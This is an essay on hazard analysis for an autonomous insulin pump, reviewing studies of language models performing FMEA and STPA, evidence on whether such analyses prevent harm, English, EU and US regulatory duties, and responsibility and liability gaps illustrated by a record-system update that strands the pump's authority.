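A language model can produce a long list of hazards in minutes, which appeals to hospitals that can't spare five people for a day. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on radiotherapy planning software. Experts had already analysed the software twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment in the first study and 290 for the wider workflow in the second.

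The models suggested 190 failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not included. The team judged three of these high-risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the most serious, staff skip the manual checks because they assume the software or a colleague has done them. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed this was plausible, although they had safeguards against it.

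This result is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the experts' own failure modes the models would have found, because the team removed those from the list. The team also didn't have a new group of experts search for the same amount of time without a model. Given the warfarin study, such a group would probably have found new risks too.

The models were worse at deciding which risks mattered. In FMEA, teams usually score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. The models' products averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts. A hospital that relied on the models' scores could spend its time on dozens of minor problems.

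*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness on a larger scale. It tested nine language models on cases from a set of 3,000 real hazard analyses of cars that accelerate or apply torque unexpectedly. Certified engineers had already described each danger and rated how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and whether they could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine a risk class.

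The models almost always identified who was at risk, but their best average score for reproducing the engineers' chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as often plausible, which does not mean that they matched the engineers' accounts. The best score for the risk class was 0.26, on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of risky cases that they wrongly placed in the lowest class, which needs no special safety measures, from 15% to 41%. Their main difficulties were leaving out important details of the situation and misjudging whether people could avoid the harm. For the insulin pump, a model would similarly have to judge whether a nurse would notice a wrong dose in time, which depends on details of the ward that the model may not have. Newer models may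 do better, but a hospital would need to test them on cases like its own.

Researchers have also automated STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on individual tasks within the method. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of control action and type of unsafe action. The model can't skip an entry and must either describe a danger or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

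Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself and checked the result against 29 safety principles for such tools. A strong pair of models covered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair covered 15. This is a generous measure of recall, because a principle counted as covered if certain words appeared in the text. They also list typical faults in such tools, including citing safety standards that don't exist and writing constraints too vague to test. They disclose that one of their early results disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

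Comparing one model's list with another's is also difficult. The tool at first reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. Even models that agree could all miss the same local habit, because they may have learned from many of the same published analyses. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) warns that language models may overlook rare dangers and those that arise from interactions. It recommends testing the models on unpublished or newly written cases and comparing the results with expert analyses.

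For now, a sensible use for a language model is to suggest additional hazards after staff have made their own list. Staff who see the model's list first may overlook hazards it leaves out.

### Which hazards later cause harm

A longer list is useful only if it includes the events that go on to hurt patients. Two hospital teams had used FMEA to predict what could go wrong with the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared these predictions with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals.

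Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had foreseen. With so few incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 79%. Seven of the nine unforeseen incidents were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports. The teams may have concentrated on what could go wrong while giving a drug and not considered that nobody might give it.

Their scores were also a poor guide to how often each failure appeared in the reports. Shebl and colleagues object to the scoring itself, because it multiplies numbers that show only an order. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8, although a frequent, minor failure and a rare, severe one call for different responses.

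Underreporting weakens this check. The reports that matched the teams' predictions also described minor harm at most, so the study can't show whether FMEA finds fatal hazards. The FRAM study of insulin described earlier made a similar check but didn't compare FRAM with another method.

A hospital group could run a better test cheaply. Before new pumps arrived, separate teams would analyse the same unit with STPA, FRAM, SHERPA and FMEA, and each would choose its 20 most important hazards, so that no method gained an advantage by producing a longer list. An independent person would keep the lists sealed for two years. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each list would then count how many of the harmful events in that period each list had included. Several teams would have to use each method, so that differences between teams weren't mistaken for differences between methods.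 The hospitals would also have to record which hazards they had fixed, because a correct prediction that led to a fix would otherwise be counted as wrong.

### Whether analysis reduces harm

There is very little evidence on whether the analysis methods find the hazards that matter. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes a study of needlestick injuries in dental clinics, in which the injury rate fell by about three-quarters after an FMEA. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the FMEA rather than from extra attention to needles or chance.

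A fall in risk scores is even weaker evidence, because the people who proposed the changes usually assign the new scores. The changes may also create new risks elsewhere, since Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the remedies in radiotherapy studies tended to add to staff workload.

A randomised trial could answer the question without waiting for autonomous pumps. Researchers would recruit intensive care units that give insulin by ordinary infusion and assign half of them to carry out a hazard analysis. The other half would spend the same number of hours in an ordinary meeting about insulin safety, and both groups would have the same budget for changes. The comparison group needs the meeting because Potts and colleagues suspect that simply discussing risks may improve safety as much as identifying hazards does.

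The main outcome could be the share of insulin patients whose blood sugar falls below 4 mmol/L in the following year. Researchers should measure this from blood tests rather than incident reports, because staff who have just analysed hazards may report more incidents. They would also need to count dangerously high readings, since a unit could avoid low readings by giving everyone too little insulin.

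Suppose 10% of patients normally have such a low and the analysis reduces this to 8%. A study would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if patients were independent. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same unit, the number rises to about 9,600, or 48 units in each group.

Finding the best method would be much harder. If one method reduced the figure to 9% and another left it at 10%, the trial would need about 200 units for each method. Researchers could realistically learn whether hazard analysis helps patients, but they may never have enough hospitals to rank STPA, FRAM and FMEA by the harm they prevent.

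## Who writes, keeps and answers for the specification

Someone has to deal with each hazard that a hazard analysis lists. Assigning that work is hard for the insulin pump because nobody controls the whole system. One company makes the pump, another supplies the record system, and the hospital decides how to connect them and how many nurses to employ. The law sets out most of the duties for each part, but far fewer for how the parts interact.

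### England's two standards

Medical device law starts from the "intended purpose", the use that the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. The manufacturer must manage the risks of that use, normally by following ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management. So the manufacturer decides what context the device has to be safe in.

England adds two standards for health IT, such as electronic patient records. The NHS adopted both in 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions to 2018. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital must assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. This division is sensible because the manufacturer knows the product but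 may not know how each hospital will use it.

Neither standard covers the insulin pump. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* gives dosing software inside an infusion pump as its example of a product outside both. NHS Digital also recommends the standards for all digital products in health and social care except software built into a physical device, and again uses an infusion pump as the example. If the same dosing software ran inside the record system, both standards would apply to it.

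Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that a manufacturer following DCB0129 must give the hospital its safety case report, whereas a device manufacturer following ISO 14971 can keep its risk analysis private and need only disclose the remaining risks in the instructions or on the label. The hospital would therefore receive a safety case for the record system but not for the insulin pump.

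The standards are also weaker in law than the word "mandatory" suggests. NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* quotes the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which says health bodies "must have regard to" them. In practice, this means a hospital has to consider them and needs a good reason to depart from them. They apply to manufacturers indirectly, because DCB0160 requires the hospital to buy only from those that comply with DCB0129. Parliament has since allowed new standards to carry a duty to comply, from July 2025, and to extend that duty to IT suppliers, from February 2026. The 2018 versions keep the duty to "have regard" until NHS England replaces them. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) still lists DCB0160 as active, and gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising both standards.

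### An update that cancels the pump's authority

Suppose a doctor must renew each insulin order every 24 hours, and the pump may change the rate only while the record shows an active order. The record system used to extend the existing order at each renewal. After an update, it closes the old order and opens an identical new one, which gives auditors a cleaner history. The nurse's screen looks the same, but the pump is still linked to the old order.

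When the doctor renews the order at 2 a.m., the pump loses its authority to adjust the insulin rate. As its specification requires, it freezes the rate and sends a notice. The nurse checks the record, finds an active order, assumes the notice is a glitch and moves on to the next bed. Half an hour later, the patient's feeding tube blocks. The insulin keeps running at the old rate, the patient's blood sugar falls, and the patient is injured.

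Macrae uses the term "invisible automation" for weak arrangements for keeping people aware of what an automated system is doing. In this case, the nurse had two sources of information about the pump, and the more familiar one was misleading.

| Party | Duty under the English rules | What it could miss and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Record supplier | Assess the clinical risks of the update (DCB0129) | That a pump tracks individual orders |
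| Pump manufacturer | Manage the pump's risks (device law) | That another company would change how orders renew |
| Hospital | Assess the update in its own setting (DCB0160) | Very little, because its duty covers local connections |
| Device regulator | Oversee the pump | The whole event, because nobody changed the pump |

The hospital therefore had to foresee the failure. Shahidipour lists integration with other systems among the local risks the hospital must document, and DCB0160 covers maintenance as well as first use. But the hospital was badly placed to do this. It needed to know that the pump follows one particular order instead of looking for any active one, and that information was probably in the pump manufacturer's files. The hospital could have found this out by connecting a pump to a test copy of the record system and running the test past a renewal, but a one-afternoon test would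 have missed the problem.

NHS Digital advises that a hospital "may wish to consider" ISO/IEC 80001-1, a standard for managing the risks of connecting devices to the hospital's network. This optional standard is the rule that comes closest to the whole-system view of safety.

If the hospital's own engineers had written the software that links the pump to the record, the hospital could also have had a manufacturer's duties. IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024), from the professional body for medical physicists and engineers, explains that a group producing medical device software acts as its manufacturer. If both companies had followed a national guide to connecting their products, the guide's publisher would probably not have shared the duty. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* describes such a guide for decision-support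 software. NHS Digital's safety group endorsed how the guide's developers had managed safety, but left the risk with the manufacturer and the hospital.

NHS England knows about this gap. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance and complex interactions between systems among the areas missing from the standards. However, the consultation may not close the gap. NHS England asks whether the standards should cover links with third-party systems, accountability for risks that pass between systems, and AI, but it asks this in the section on guidance and wider support. Changes to the binding text will probably come from answers to a different section. In that section, NHS England asks whether the standards should apply to medical devices, so a revised version could cover the pump.

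### What European and American rules would add

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reported after a political agreement in May 2026 that medical devices with AI would remain subject to both these rules and device law. An autonomous pump sold in the EU would almost certainly be one of these devices.

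None of these duties applies to the pump yet. According to the European Parliament, they will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is 2 December 2027. Device makers had wanted a single set of rules, and MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption but medical devices did not. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly addresses the complaint by letting the European Commission limit requirements that device law already covers equally well.

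The Act would have given investigators better logs of the 2 a.m. failure but probably would not have prevented it. The record system in the example contains no AI, so the update is outside the Act. Adding AI might not change that. Under the amended rules, an AI component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A supplier could say that a tool for tidying up old orders is meant to save time. The high-risk rules would then probably not cover the tool, even though a pump relied on its output, unless the tool itself counted as a medical device.

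The United States has concentrated on a different problem, which is how a manufacturer can improve its software without seeking approval each time. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
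- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For the pump, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain its blood sugar prediction software every six months. The new version would have to predict at least as well as the old one on 2,000 stored patient records, and cause no more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar than the old one in simulation. Using the pump for newborns would fall outside its intended use and require a new application. The plan settles in advance which changes need approval, as developers in the SAM interviews wanted. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning, and the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator published joint principles for such plans in 2023.

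An FDA plan fits the view that specifications need revising in use, but it covers only revisions that the manufacturer can predict and carry out itself. It would not cover the update to the record system, because the manufacturer made neither the update nor the system.

| Rule | How it treats the specification | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| UK device law with ISO 14971 | The manufacturer describes the use in advance | Later changes to other companies' products |
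| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer describes the product and the hospital checks its own setting | Software inside devices, and most of the link between two suppliers |
| EU AI Act | The provider describes the use in advance and monitors it | Products without AI that supply the AI's information |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer revises it within agreed limits | Changes that anyone else makes |

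These rules reflect little of the resilience engineering approach. Device manufacturers have to test whether people can use their products, but none of these rules requires anyone to compare the written context with ordinary work on the ward before the pump arrives.

### A general-purpose model at the bedside

Intended purpose is a poor test of whether device law covers a general-purpose language model. A nurse might paste six hours of pump readings into a chatbot and ask whether to override the pump. If the developer sells the chatbot for general writing and rules out medical use, it has no intended medical purpose, and device law may not apply.

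In England, if the hospital supplied the chatbot and staff use it in direct care, DCB0160 applies, and the hospital must make sure the developer complies with DCB0129. A company that never meant to sell a medical product is unlikely to have complied. If the nurse used the chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has not deployed it, and nobody has assessed the risk.

The AI Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that set up the chatbot to advise on insulin could become its provider, despite having little access to how the model works. The rule suits a decision made by the hospital much better than a single question from a nurse on a night shift.

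### Blame without control

The nurse who dismissed the notice is the easiest person to blame. Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and enough understanding of it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) apply these two conditions to clinical AI in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. People are not excused if they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence.

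AI Clinician, the sepsis software, only gives advice. The doctor controls the final decision but not how the software reaches its recommendation. If the doctor formed an independent opinion each time, that would prevent the over-reliance described earlier, but it would remove most of the software's value. The nurse with the insulin pump has even less control, because the pump acts without the nurse's approval.

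A "responsibility gap" arises when a machine causes harm and nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. The pump's engineers did not control the record system, and the record supplier's engineers may not have known the pump existed. Habli and colleagues want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians. They accept that none of these people fully meets the traditional conditions, and conclude that the idea of responsibility needs updating.

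Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap during design. Clinicians, engineers and others would work through borderline cases, compare their judgements with their wider principles, and revise both until the two were consistent. They might discuss, for example, whether the pump should ever freeze the insulin rate when it loses its authority. If they decided that it should, the people who made that choice could be identified. But Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover harm from events after the design stage, and this update came years later.

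### Who pays the patient

Legal liability is a separate question, because a court can award compensation without anyone deserving moral blame. Burton and colleagues examine it under English law. If a nurse negligently injures a patient at work, the hospital must pay even if it did nothing wrong, under a rule called vicarious liability. The rule requires that a person committed a legal wrong, and a pump is not a legal person. A hospital that replaces a nurse's decision with a pump's therefore reduces its own liability, and this "liability gap" may leave the patient uncompensated.

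The injured patient has other routes, but each has an obstacle:

- **The hospital's own negligence.** The patient must show that the hospital was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the equipment, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.
- **A defective product.** The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not require proof of fault, but the pump must be less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. That is hard to argue if it meets official standards. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product.
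- **The manufacturer's negligence.** The patient must show that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger when the product left its control.

In the 2 a.m. case, the pump met its specification, and its surroundings changed afterwards. The record supplier sent its update over a network, and Burton and colleagues doubt that software supplied without a physical medium counts as a product under the 1987 Act. A 2024 EU directive removes that doubt for member states by treating software as a product. They must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but it does not bind the UK.

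The patient's best claim is probably that the hospital should have tested the update. But the patient also has a reason to claim that the nurse was negligent in ignoring the notice. If a court agreed, the hospital would have to pay without any proof that its managers or engineers were at fault. The hospital would normally bear the cost, but the finding of negligence would be against the nurse.

Burton and colleagues call their remedy "tech neutrality" and intend it to stop the law from distorting the choice between people and machines. One way to apply it to the pump would be to ask whether a nurse who gave the same doses would have been negligent and, if so, to make the hospital pay. That would compensate the patient without blaming the nurse on duty. However, the comparison is awkward when the pump makes a mistake that no nurse would make, such as following a closed order.

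### Where more of the duty could go

Giving manufacturers more of the work makes economic sense. If 100 hospitals use the same pump with the same record system, and each spends ten days analysing the connection properly, they spend 1,000 days on nearly identical work. Manufacturers could also hand over their risk analysis, as DCB0129 already requires for health IT. But manufacturers decide their product's intended purpose, so they can respond to heavier duties by narrowing it. A manufacturer might state that its pump is only for units where nurses record every feeding change within ten minutes. It would then have to defend the pump in a narrower context, and each hospital would have to prove that it qualified.

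Only hospitals can see the pump, the record and the nurses together. Despotou and colleagues showed how a hospital might use this position by outlining a safety case for a whole emergency department service instead of a product. They assigned each safety control to an owner, either the hospital or the IT developer. They judged the method useful from their own experience, which is weak evidence but shows that it is feasible. The obstacle is capacity, as NHS England's focus groups reported that clinical safety officers' skills and support vary between organisations.

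Of the three, only regulators can compel two competing companies to share information. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. People who answer such a call tend to have a complaint or a commercial interest, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

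The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare followed with its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. The recommendations include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged approvals to learner drivers' L-plates. The Commission can only advise, and the government has promised a separate response.

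This approach puts more emphasis on revising specifications already in use than the present rules do. It would help with faults that show up early, but the pump's provisional period could have ended years before the record system changed. Stricter approval could also make compensation harder to get, because a product that meets official standards is difficult to call defective. If regulators take on more of the specification, Parliament would need to review liability at the same time.

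A more specific remedy for the gap between the two products is the modular safety case, which Adler and Klaes (2022) propose in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. Each supplier states what its component guarantees and what that component needs from others, and the manufacturer of the complete system checks that these guarantees and needs match. The company operating the system makes a separate claim about how it uses the system. In their example, an infrared camera can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so it becomes a restriction on what the workers wear.

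One stated need for the pump would be that an order keeps its identity until a doctor ends it. The record supplier would have to accept or reject that condition, and would know when an update was about to break it. The hospital would check that the pump and the record system fit together, because only the hospital assembles the complete system. The MHRA could require both companies to publish their conditions. The hospital would remain responsible for assumptions about nurses, like the rule about clothing.

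Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The proposal focused on industrial machinery, not hospitals, and it works only for conditions that somebody has noticed. The pump's engineers may have linked the software to an order number because that was the obvious way to program it, without realizing they were making an assumption about another company's product.
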